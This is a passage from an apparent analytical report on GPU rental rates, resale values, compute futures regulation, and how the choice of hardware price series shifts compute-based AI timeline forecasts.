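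Such an index would also have missed computing that Chinese companies rented in third countries, often in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026 the controls mostly governed where chips went, so a company in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. For Chinese developers who could do this, the international rental rate probably measured the cost of compute better than any price for a smuggled server. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to close this route. Operators already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so Chinese and international rental rates could start to diverge in early 2027.

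## Cloud rental rates

Companies that don't own AI chips can rent them from hyperscalers, the large general-purpose clouds run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. A customer can rent on demand, paying by the hour and stopping at any time, or on the spot market, where the price is lower but the provider can take the machine back. Larger customers sign contracts that reserve capacity for months or years. The same chip rents for very different amounts under these arrangements, so a rental index depends heavily on which arrangement it tracks.

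### How analysts build rental indices

The simplest indices collect the prices that providers post on their websites. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) does this for the research firm AIMultiple, covering 17 GPU models at 75 providers. For each GPU, it takes each provider's median price for the month and then the median across providers, so a tiny marketplace counts as much as Microsoft. It excludes negotiated contracts. GetDeploying, a website that compares cloud providers, also tracks posted on-demand prices.

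Posted prices leave out most of the market because, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), customers rent most GPU capacity under private contracts of at least six months. The firm therefore surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range of prices for a one-year H100 contract. It checks the answers against transaction data and a few deals it arranges itself. The firm chose one-year contracts because customers turn to them when they can't get enough capacity elsewhere, so the price reacts quickly when supply tightens. The index doesn't cover what the largest AI laboratories pay, since they mostly sign for four or five years, often for tens of thousands of GPUs at a time.

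SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly index that mixes posted and contract prices. Its software collects one price an hour from each cloud, marketplace or aggregator and averages them, giving hyperscalers more weight. For the H100, the firm blends in its survey results. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the calculation limits the effect of providers entering or leaving the sample, rejects implausible jumps and, for a limited time, replaces a missing price with the last one recorded. These rules keep errors out of the index, but they can also delay its response to a real price jump.

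Two other firms, Silicon Data and Ornn, publish daily benchmarks intended for financial markets. According to *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, Silicon Data collects prices from cloud providers, hyperscalers, data-centre operators and private rental deals, and converts them into standard hourly rates for the H100 and B200. Ornn's benchmarks cover chips that include the H200 and B200.

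### The fall and the reversal

H100 rents fell for more than two years after the shortage of 2023. SemiAnalysis' figures show the fall and the sudden end to it, in dollars per GPU per hour:

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| 2024 Q2 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| 2024 Q4 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
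| 2025 Q2 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The firm's headline prices for a one-year contract, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, are the midpoints of these ranges. The ranges don't overlap, so a few unusual deals can't explain the 38% rise.

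Rents for the older H100 rose, although most analysts had expected them to keep falling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, arrived in large numbers. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generators, and companies running open-weight models. Supply also tightened because some cloud operators delayed or cancelled new data-centre capacity after memory prices soared and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen.

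By March, customers were struggling to rent an H100, H200 or B200 on a contract of any length. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some tenants renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Cloud providers could also insist on longer contracts and larger advance payments, so the hourly rate understates how much worse the terms became for customers.

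Later figures suggest that prices rose further. Ornn's B200 benchmark rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). In November 2026, Sarı found median posted H100 prices of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity. Both are well above SemiAnalysis' ranges from a year earlier, but the two sources sample different providers, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

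Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rents to the release of new AI models, which need more memory than older ones. The timing fits, but companies released major models so often in this period that almost any price rise would have followed one closely.

The measured trend in rents depends heavily on the end date. The midpoint rent for a one-year H100 contract fell 21% a year between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, but only 8% a year if the series runs to April 2026. Both series begin in a shortage, when rents included a scarcity premium. The shorter one ends when supply was plentiful, so it exaggerates the underlying decline. The longer one ends in another shortage, so the two premiums partly cancel out.

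### Why trackers disagree

In October 2025, an H100 rented for about $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract, while SemiAnalysis' composite index was $2.84. Microsoft's Azure charged $6.98 on demand in one American region, about four times the contract rate, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026).

Contract length explains part of the gap. Customers who commit for a year get a lower rate because the provider no longer risks the chip sitting idle. The discount changes with market conditions. In October 2025, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' on-demand range was 53% above the one-year midpoint. By March, the one-year price had risen almost to October's on-demand level, and on-demand capacity had sold out. An index that mixes the two prices can move when customers switch between contract types, even if neither price changes.

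Contract and on-demand prices also react at different speeds. Providers usually leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so changes in demand affect how much of the capacity customers use. Once capacity is full, the provider may raise the price in one step. SemiAnalysis' composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while contract rates rose 38%. Since the composite includes the contract survey, either the survey has little weight in it or other prices fell slightly. Either way, someone reading only the composite would have missed the reversal.

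Tunguz, by contrast, holds that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. In early 2026, however, contract prices rose first. The one-year H100 rate had been climbing since January, while Ornn's B200 benchmark was still at $2.31 in early March. That was slightly less than the price of a one-year H100 contract that month, although the B200 is more than twice as fast.

Provider type matters even more. Sarı found that on-demand H200 prices in November 2026 ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Azure. Some of the difference pays for support, networking, security and the convenience of staying with a company's existing cloud. Because hyperscalers charge so much more, their weight in an index can determine its level and sometimes its movement. Barkr cites a report that Amazon cut its H100 prices by 44% in June 2025. SemiAnalysis' composite, which gives hyperscalers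 extra weight, was 16% lower in July than its average for the previous quarter, while the one-year contract midpoint was only 5% lower. Amazon's cut probably explains much of that gap.

Many posted prices are for machines that nobody can rent. On 5 November 2026, Sarı could confirm that capacity was available for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. Sarı could not confirm any for AMD's MI300X, but 84% of its listings gave no information on stock, so some may have been available. These are percentages of listings, not of chips. If the cheapest providers sell out first and leave their old prices online, the median posted price will be below what a new customer has to pay. Tunguz observed that the spread of B200 prices across providers more than doubled between September 2025 and April 2026, which fits this pattern, since some providers were still offering B200s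 at close to H200 prices.

Composition effects cause the largest distortion in Sarı's index. It includes a group of GPUs released in 2024 or later, whose median rent rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, or 57% a year. The group consists of four chips, each with equal weight, and the November median is simply the average of the middle two:

| GPU | Median on-demand price, November 2026 |
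|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $0.72 |
| MI300X | $2.92 |
| B200 | $7.99 |
| B300 | $9.32 |
| Group median | $5.45 |

Nvidia didn't release the RTX 5090 or the B300 until 2025, and buyers received hardly any Blackwell chips before the last quarter of 2024. The $2.12 at the start is therefore probably the price of the MI300X alone. If so, the price of the only chip present at both dates rose from $2.12 to $2.92, or about 17% a year. About two-thirds of the rise in the group median, measured in logs, would then come from the arrival of more powerful chips. The median is also sensitive to which chips are included, since dropping the RTX 5090, a gaming card, would raise it from $5.45 to $7.99.

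GetDeploying avoids this problem by comparing only models it had priced at both dates, and it finds that rents rose 26% over a year. Such a matched-model comparison better shows whether rents went up. Its usual weakness is that it misses the improvements in new products, but this matters little when measuring a shortage.

Sarı's other groups have a similar weakness. The group of GPUs from 2020 to 2023 includes the H100, but the group's November median of $1.60 is the price of the L40S, a mid-range card. The group's price rose 19% over the two years, which is weak evidence of how the H100's price changed. The price of the oldest group, GPUs from before 2020, fell 40%.

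### What a rent implies about the hardware

To connect a rental rate to the cost of a chip, consider an owner who buys a GPU, rents it out for a year and then sells it. If competition leaves the owner with no excess profit, the year's rent must cover three costs:

rent ≈ P(r + d) + o

Here P is what the GPU and its share of the server are worth at the start of the year, and r is the interest rate, or more generally the yearly return that investors require. The term d is the fraction of P that the owner expects to lose during the year, and o is the yearly running cost, mainly electricity, cooling, space and maintenance. Economists call the right-hand side the user cost of capital. Hashrate Index gives cloud operators an equivalent calculation, in which revenue is the hourly rate multiplied by utilisation (the share of hours that customers pay for) and by the hours in the year.

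A chip that customers rent 80% of the time earns income for 7,008 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The same chip brings in about $11,900 a year at $1.70 an hour and about $16,500 at $2.35, roughly $4,600 more.

The running cost is hard to estimate. Hashrate Index reports that operators often quote gross margins of 55% to 65% after power and maintenance, which suggests that those two costs take 35% to 45% of revenue. The following example assumes running costs of $4,500 a year, or 38% of revenue at the lower rent. It also assumes that the GPU and its share of the server are worth $30,000, roughly in line with dealers' asking prices for refurbished H100 servers, and that investors require a 10% return.

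| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract rate | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| Yearly income at 80% use | $11,900 | $16,500 |
| Left after running costs | $7,400 | $12,000 |
| Share of the chip's value | 25% | 40% |
| Loss of value the rent would cover after a 10% return | 15% | 30% |

The owner would break even if the chip lost 15% of its value in a year at the October rent, or 30% at the March rent. With a chip value of $40,000, the figures would be 9% and 20%. Nobody had reason to think in March that H100s were about to lose value twice as fast, so either the chip had risen in value or owners were earning a scarcity premium.

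At a given P, a longer expected life reduces the rent that the owner needs, because the chip loses less value each year (a lower d). Longer life can therefore explain the higher rent only by making the chip more valuable, which increases P. As SemiAnalysis points out, a higher rent can also lengthen a chip's life. Owners keep a chip in service as long as its rent exceeds its running costs, so in the example they switch it off when the rate falls below about $0.64 an hour.

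Resale prices therefore help to separate the two explanations. Barkr's index of second-hand GPU prices averaged about 108 in the last quarter of 2025 and reached 118.2 in March 2026, a rise of about 9%, or 12% from its December low. If the value of the example chip rose by 9% to 12%, the owner would need an extra $700 to $900 of rent a year. That would account for 15% to 20% of the additional $4,600, and the rest would be scarcity premium.

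The same data suggest that second-hand buyers expected the shortage to ease. Rental income after running costs rose 61%, so buyers who expected the increase to last for the rest of the chip's life should have been willing to pay about 61% more. Buyers actually paid 9% to 12% more, or about $2,800 to $3,600, which equals seven to ten months of the extra rent.

These estimates are rough. Barkr's index covers many GPU models, and used prices may adjust slowly to rents. Higher memory prices also made new servers more expensive, which would raise the price of used ones even if rents hadn't changed. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the revenue owners gain because chips are idle less often when capacity sells out, which price indexes don't measure. An owner who went from 80% use at $1.70 to 95% use at $2.35 would have earned 64% more revenue, although the rent rose only 38%.

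### Resale values and depreciation

The formula needs a figure for yearly depreciation, and published estimates differ widely. According to Barkr, a GPU loses 30% to 40% of its list price in its first year and then holds its value for two to four years. Barkr put the resale price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 in spring 2026, down from more than $40,000 in late 2023. Its rule of thumb doesn't fit this H100 figure, because a 30% to 40% loss from the $34,000 release price would leave at most $23,800.

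Friedman, in *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, gives much lower prices, which fall with age from $18,000 to $25,000 for an H100 less than a year old, to $12,000 to $18,000 at one to two years, and $7,000 to $12,000 after that. The midpoint price drops 30% between the first and second age groups and 37% between the second and third.

The estimate of a normal rent depends on which of these sources is used. With Friedman's prices, the same running costs and a 10% return, an owner needs about $1.88 an hour in the first year and about $1.64 in the second, so the October 2025 rent of $1.70 would be close to the competitive level. If an H100 were instead worth $27,500 and losing no value, as Barkr's plateau implies, $1.03 an hour would be enough, and even the lowest rent in the cycle would have included a large premium.

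Barkr argues that the resale and rental markets have separated because companies also buy GPUs for reasons such as control over their data and predictable costs. Its resale price index averaged about 8% more in the last quarter of 2025 than in July 2024, while one-year H100 rents fell about a quarter. This is consistent with the rent formula if investors accept a lower return or expect the chip to keep its value for longer than they used to. But Barkr sells valuations of GPUs that lenders hold as collateral, and its index starts after the steep fall from the 2023 peak.

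Company accounts provide another estimate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all began spreading the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. A six-year schedule charges 17% of the original price each year, close to the 15% that the October rent would cover in the example. Amazon later cut the period to five years for some of its servers, which reduced its profit by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. Managers estimate these periods, and their estimates affect reported profits, so the accounts are weaker evidence than prices.

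Older GPUs can stay in service for a long time. Azure retired its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after introducing them, by Barkr's estimate. Some providers still listed the V100 at a median of $0.99 an hour in November 2026. But chips can lose value while still in service. The median rent for Sarı's oldest group fell 22% a year from October 2024, even as rents for newer chips rose.

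MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026) presents the dispute over depreciation as a question about technology. It argues that rents for older GPUs would be far lower in 2026 if coding agents such as Claude Code had not created new demand. Long chip lives therefore depend on people continuing to find valuable new uses for compute. The 2026 rents are good evidence that H100s were worth a lot that year, but weak evidence that 2026 chips will be worth as much in 2030.

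### Compute futures

A futures market could show how long traders expect high rents to last. A futures contract sets a price today for something to be delivered later. If traders expected H100 rents to fall by half within two years, the contract for a month two years ahead would be priced at about half the current rent, apart from any premium for bearing risk. Futures prices are well suited to showing expectations about compute because unused GPU time can't be stored. Traders can buy oil now and store it to sell later, which ties its future price to the present one.

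CME, the Chicago exchange group, planned to launch futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices on 5 October 2026. Each contract would cover a month's rent for one GPU, up to three years ahead, and would settle in cash rather than computing time.

CME's compute futures have not launched. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, first extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). CME then agreed to a second delay of 60 days, so trading can't begin before 2027 (金融界, 2026, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*). In return, CME asked the regulator to keep other regulated exchanges from listing similar contracts in the meantime. ICE, another exchange group, and the prediction market Kalshi have announced plans for similar products. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026)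 reported in August that Kalshi already offered one, but the November coverage describes its product as still in development.

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) raises concerns about the same weaknesses that make rental indices disagree. It notes that most of the market's value lies in private deals and that some indices use posted rates, which cloud providers set. A provider holding futures that settle on such an index could move the settlement price by changing its posted rates. The CFTC also asks whether a provider could shift an index by moving capacity onto or away from a marketplace that supplies the index's data.

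*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations and individuals responded. Andrawes Bahou, head of the AI start-up Compute Desk, warned that someone would eventually manipulate any index built on on-demand and short-term rentals, because few deals take place there and moving the price is cheap. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, has pointed out that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. Supporters of the contracts, including the trading firms DRW and Jump Trading, want a way to lock in future rents. Both firms would trade the contracts.

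Even an honest index may not suit every user. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that a futures contract protects a customer only if the index follows the price of the capacity the customer uses. An index of H100 rents would give little protection to an AI laboratory with a five-year contract for GB300s. H100 futures would likewise be useful for forecasting H100 rents but not the price of compute in general, since most of the fall in that price has come from newer chips.

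### Rent per unit of performance

Most trackers quote dollars per GPU-hour, which treats an hour on a B200 as the same product as an hour on an H100. The simplest adjustment divides the rent by the chip's speed relative to the H100, which gives a price for the computing that an H100 does in an hour. The table applies this to Sarı's median on-demand prices for November 2026:

| GPU | Rent per hour | Peak speed relative to H100 | Rent per H100-equivalent hour |
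|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | 0.31 | $6.20 |
| H100 | $3.92 | 1.0 | $3.92 |
| H200 | $4.61 | 1.0 | $4.61 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 2.5 | $3.20 |
| B300 | $9.32 | 2.3 | $4.05 |

The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, except the B300's, which is for 8-bit. The A100 has the lowest rent in the table but the highest cost per unit of peak performance. The B200 costs twice as much per hour as the H100 but 18% less per unit of peak performance.

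Renters gain much less from the B200 than buyers do. At a purchase price of $30,000 to $40,000, a B200 offers 1.6 to 2.2 times the peak performance per dollar of an H100 at $26,000. At posted rental rates, it offers only 1.2 times as much. Either cloud providers were charging a larger scarcity premium on the newer chip or the posted prices don't reflect what most customers paid. Reserved prices suggest that providers pass on more of the gain to customers with contracts. Sarı's median reserved rate is $5.02 for the B300 and $3.26 for the H100, which makes the B300 a third cheaper per unit of 8-bit performance, although the two medians come from different sets of providers.

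The result is different when the chips are compared by measured speed. Barkr cites Nvidia's results on MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed tests, in which the B200 was about 2.2 times as fast as the H100 at fine-tuning a language model and about twice as fast at training one from scratch. At those speeds, an H100-equivalent hour on the B200 costs $3.63 for fine-tuning and $4.00 for training from scratch, compared with $3.92 on the H100 itself. At posted prices in November 2026, a developer training a model from scratch saved no money by renting the newer chip.

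The gains are larger for running big models. In another MLPerf test, which used a model with 405 billion parameters, Nvidia's GB200 rack system generated up to 3.4 times as much output per GPU as an eight-GPU H200 server. At Sarı's median H200 rent of $4.61 an hour, a GB200 would be cheaper per unit of output for that work at any rent below about $15.70 an hour.

Comparing chips by memory can also reverse the ranking. The H200 costs 18% more to rent than the H100 for the same peak speed, but a third less per gigabyte of memory, because it has 141 GB against the H100's 80 GB. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a commercial tool for estimating the full cost of running AI hardware, gives dollars per unit of computation, per million tokens and per unit of memory bandwidth, since each suits a different kind of work.

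Adjusting for quality also changes the trend. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the H100 fell 30% a year from the second half of 2023 to March 2026. For a customer who switched to the B200, at the firm's composite price of $3.68 an hour in April 2026, the price of an H100-equivalent hour fell from $6.62 to $1.47, or 45% a year. Based on the B200's measured training speed, about 2.1 times the H100's, the price fell 41% a year.

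Part of that decline comes from starting in a shortage. If rents in late 2023 were 50% above their normal level, the annual fall would be 35% instead of 45%. A premium on the B200 in April 2026 would have the opposite effect, making the measured fall too small. Ornn's benchmark for that chip had reached $4.95 by the end of that month, and at that price the fall since 2023 would be 38% a year.

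## How each price series changes compute-based timelines

Many AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, depend on how fast computation gets cheaper, and different price series give different rates. From 2023 to 2025, the industry's average dollar bought 49% more performance each year. But a customer who kept renting the same chips while rents rose 26% in a year got about 21% less computation per dollar. How much these differences change a forecast depends on how fast its other inputs are growing.

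### From spending to a date

A compute-based forecast starts with a threshold, the amount of computation that the forecaster thinks would be enough to train an AI system with the ability in question. The forecaster then estimates when a developer will have that much. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does this in two steps. Investment in training and hardware price-performance together give physical compute, the number of operations a developer can pay for. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so multiplying by the algorithmic gain gives effective compute:

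effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

When quantities multiply, their growth rates in OOMs add. Suppose the threshold is G OOMs above today's effective compute, and spending, operations per dollar and algorithms improve by s, h and a OOMs a year. The wait in years is then

T = G / (s + h + a)

The choice of price series affects only h. The trend in FLOP/s per dollar can stand in for the trend in operations per dollar as long as chips' working lives and usage don't change.

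Forecasts may also need to account for the length of training runs. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* splits growth in training compute into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). Longer runs added 0.18 OOMs a year, slightly more than the fastest of the main price trends. If spending means rent, s already includes this growth, because a longer run costs more. If it means the value of the chips, the forecaster has to add growth in run length separately. That growth can't continue for long, because at 1.53-fold a year, a run that lasts 100 days today would last 19 years a decade from now.

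### Cotra's price assumptions

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the computation required on comparisons with biology, such as how much computation a human brain does in a lifetime or all animal brains did during evolution. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the resulting estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

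For hardware, Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per dollar. Epoch AI notes that this was a compromise between the Moore's law rate of doubling every one or two years, which held until the mid-2000s, and the doubling every three to four years that she found for 2008 to 2018. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, extending the slower trend for decades seemed wrong to Cotra because the faster one had lasted longer and survived several changes of technology. She also expected chips specialised for deep learning to bring a one-off improvement within five to ten years. Still, she thought her hardware forecasts were the most likely of all her estimates to contain errors that an expert could point out, because she hadn't consulted chip specialists.

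Epoch AI's 2022 launch-price trend, a doubling every 2.46 years, supported Cotra's rate. Her starting level was much less stable. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and in 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, or 9.5 times as much. She had three reasons:

- She had based the first figure on Nvidia's V100, and the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful.
- She had used the public rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, but big companies paid two to three times less.
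- She had assumed that training runs use a third of a chip's peak speed, and the share had since risen to about half.

The midpoints of the three ranges multiply to about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), so the three reasons account for the whole revision. Only the discount for big companies concerns the choice of price series. With compute per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, that discount is equivalent to between 2.5 and 4 years of hardware progress.

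The choice of price series also affects whether the revised level looks right. Hadshar compared it with a 2023 Epoch AI estimate and found that computation was already cheaper than Cotra had forecast for 2025. Rental prices suggest the opposite. In the second quarter of 2025, an H100 cost about $1.95 an hour on a one-year contract. At half its peak 16-bit speed, it performed 0.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, less than a quarter of Cotra's figure. The largest laboratories probably paid less, but a discount large enough to close the gap is unlikely.

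### The superforecasters' prices

Hadshar mainly wanted to run Cotra's model with other people's inputs. These came from a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, answered questions about existential risks. Either 31 or 32 of them answered each question that matched one of Cotra's inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
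| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. They didn't accept the model, though. In a survey, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, whereas the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

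The two groups were also forecasting different prices. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price on release, while Cotra's figure was what a large company would pay. Hadshar attributes most of the gap in operations per dollar to this difference. But the gap is 5.4-fold, so a two- to threefold discount for large buyers would account for only about half of it on a log scale. Some forecasters used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than those already on offer. Others argued that the pandemic had temporarily inflated hardware costs and that prices would soon fall faster.

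Even so, spending accounted for more of the change in the date than prices did. If the price of computation halves every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5 over the 15 years to 2040, a dollar will then buy about a fifth as much. Cotra expected a developer to be willing to spend $100 billion on a training run by 2040. The superforecasters' numbers imply about $130 million, nearly 800 times less.

### Davidson's model and the error in algorithms

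Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covered the period in which AI systems begin to do AI research themselves. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson set the training threshold as Cotra did, but split software and hardware research into many tasks that AI could gradually take over. In such a model, the price of compute falls faster as AI does more of the hardware research, rather than following a fixed trend.

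Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. It also describes John Crox's 2025 comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

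Closing a gap of 6 OOMs takes 10.8 years at the first rate and 5.8 at the second. The error in the rate of algorithmic progress alone was 0.36 OOMs a year, seven times the difference between Epoch AI's launch-price trend and its sales-weighted one. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured rates, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030.

### Dollars or chips in newer models

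Several newer forecasts count computing power directly instead of deriving it from a budget. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the hardware estimates for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing performance, and estimates future production from supply chain bottlenecks, which doesn't require a price trend.

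METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, presents an eight-parameter model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model treats compute growth as a trend in its own right. If compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the newest version of its model in 2026. The model forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The project states the threshold in effective compute rather than dollars or chips. It estimates the threshold in three ways: from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, from AI companies' revenue, and from how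 much AI speeds up their engineers.

The last of these gets the most weight, and chip prices matter little to it, as a simplified version shows. One author's median estimate is that AI makes engineers twice as fast today, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. An Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The second method uses revenue in dollars, but that is what customers pay for AI, not what AI companies pay for chips.

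Prices can still affect timelines through the compute forecast. One project author noted that the input series had not changed since December 2025, although he had since come to expect higher capital spending on AI. Estimating how much computation the extra spending would buy requires a price. In 2026 prices were rising for memory, servers and some chips, so the money would buy less than an old price suggests.

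Other modelling choices have moved the AI Futures Project's dates much more than a change of price series could over a few years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

### Four price series and one gap

The following illustration applies the formula for the wait to four price series, assuming a gap of 6 OOMs. This is a reasonable round number because Astral Codex Ten puts the distance Cotra's forecast had to cover at about 12 OOMs, and six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would have covered half of it. The waits are proportional to the gap, so a gap of 3 OOMs would halve every figure.

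Each column of waits is based on different assumptions. In the first, spending grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. In the second, spending stops growing. The third uses Cotra's long-run assumption that spending on the largest run will eventually grow only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. In that column, algorithms improve by 0.24 orders of magnitude a year, close to the rate implied by the 44-fold gain that researchers measured for image-recognition models between 2012 and 2019.

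| Price series | Hardware gain (OOMs a year) | Wait with spending up 2.5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | Wait with flat spending, algorithms 3-fold | Wait with spending up 3%, algorithms 0.24 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and resale prices (AI Impacts) | 0.059 | 6.4 years | 11.2 years | 19 years |
| Launch prices (Epoch AI, 2022) | 0.122 | 6.0 years | 10.0 years | 16 years |
| Sales-weighted purchase prices (Epoch AI, 2026) | 0.173 | 5.7 years | 9.2 years | 14 years |
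| Rents for the same chips, rising 26% a year | −0.10 | 7.7 years | 15.9 years | 39 years |

With rents excluded, the choice of price series moves the date by 0.7 years if spending is growing fast, two years if it is flat, and five years if algorithms slow down as well. An error in the hardware trend h matters more when s and a are small because the wait T is then longer, and a small error e changes the wait by roughly T² × e / G. The difference between launch prices and sales-weighted prices, 0.05 OOMs a year, moves the date by three or four months in the first column and about two years in the third.

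In late 2026 the leading developers were still in the first column. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would take that to $2.6 trillion a year, so the growth rate has to fall before long. Cloud companies face a similar limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow to spend more, but their spending can't outgrow their income forever. As growth in spending slows, forecasts will depend more on the price series.

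Unlike a mistake in the trend, a mistake in the level of prices shifts the date by a fixed amount, log₁₀(error) / (s + h + a). Cotra's 9.5-fold revision in 2022 is 0.98 OOMs. On the launch-price trend, it brings the date forward by one year in the first column, 1.6 years in the second and 2.6 years in the third. For a forecast of only a few years, the level can matter more than the trend. For example, the trends for resale prices and sales-weighted prices would take about three and a half years to differ by a factor of 2.5, the middle of the range that Cotra gave for big companies' discounts.

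### Why a rise in rents is a poor long-run trend

The rental row extends one year of a shortage into a permanent trend. In the third column, H100 rents would rise 26% a year for 39 years. Starting from the median on-demand rate of $3.92 in November 2026, an hour on one H100 would end up costing more than $30,000, close to the price of the whole chip at launch. Long before that, manufacturers would build more chips, since a B200 costs only about $6,400 to make, and customers would buy their own.

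The 26% figure also comes from a matched-model comparison, so it leaves out the main reason computation gets cheaper, which is that customers move to better chips. By the time a developer has 6 OOMs more effective compute, it will no longer be training on H100s.

A more reasonable treatment puts the rise in for the year in which it happened and then returns to the long-run trend. Compared with the sales-weighted trend, one year of rising rents loses 0.27 OOMs (0.173 + 0.10). If rents stayed at the higher level and then fell at the normal rate, the delay would be:

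| | Spending up 2.5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | Flat spending, algorithms 3-fold | Spending up 3%, algorithms 0.24 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rise for one year | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Rents rise until the threshold | 2.0 years | 6.7 years | 25 years |

If the scarcity premium disappeared before the developer reached the threshold, it would cause no direct delay. The shortage could still delay the developer indirectly, for example if researchers ran fewer experiments and so improved algorithms more slowly.

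Current rents also misstate what some of the most important buyers pay. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years. A rise in on-demand rates affects such a customer only when it signs new contracts.

### Converting a budget into compute during a shortage

Forecasters often estimate how many chips a company can buy by dividing its planned spending by the price of a chip. Using the launch price during a shortage makes the estimate too high. A $10 billion chip budget buys 250,000 chips at a launch price of $40,000, but only about 217,000 if sellers charge 15% more, as Nvidia planned for some systems from early 2027.

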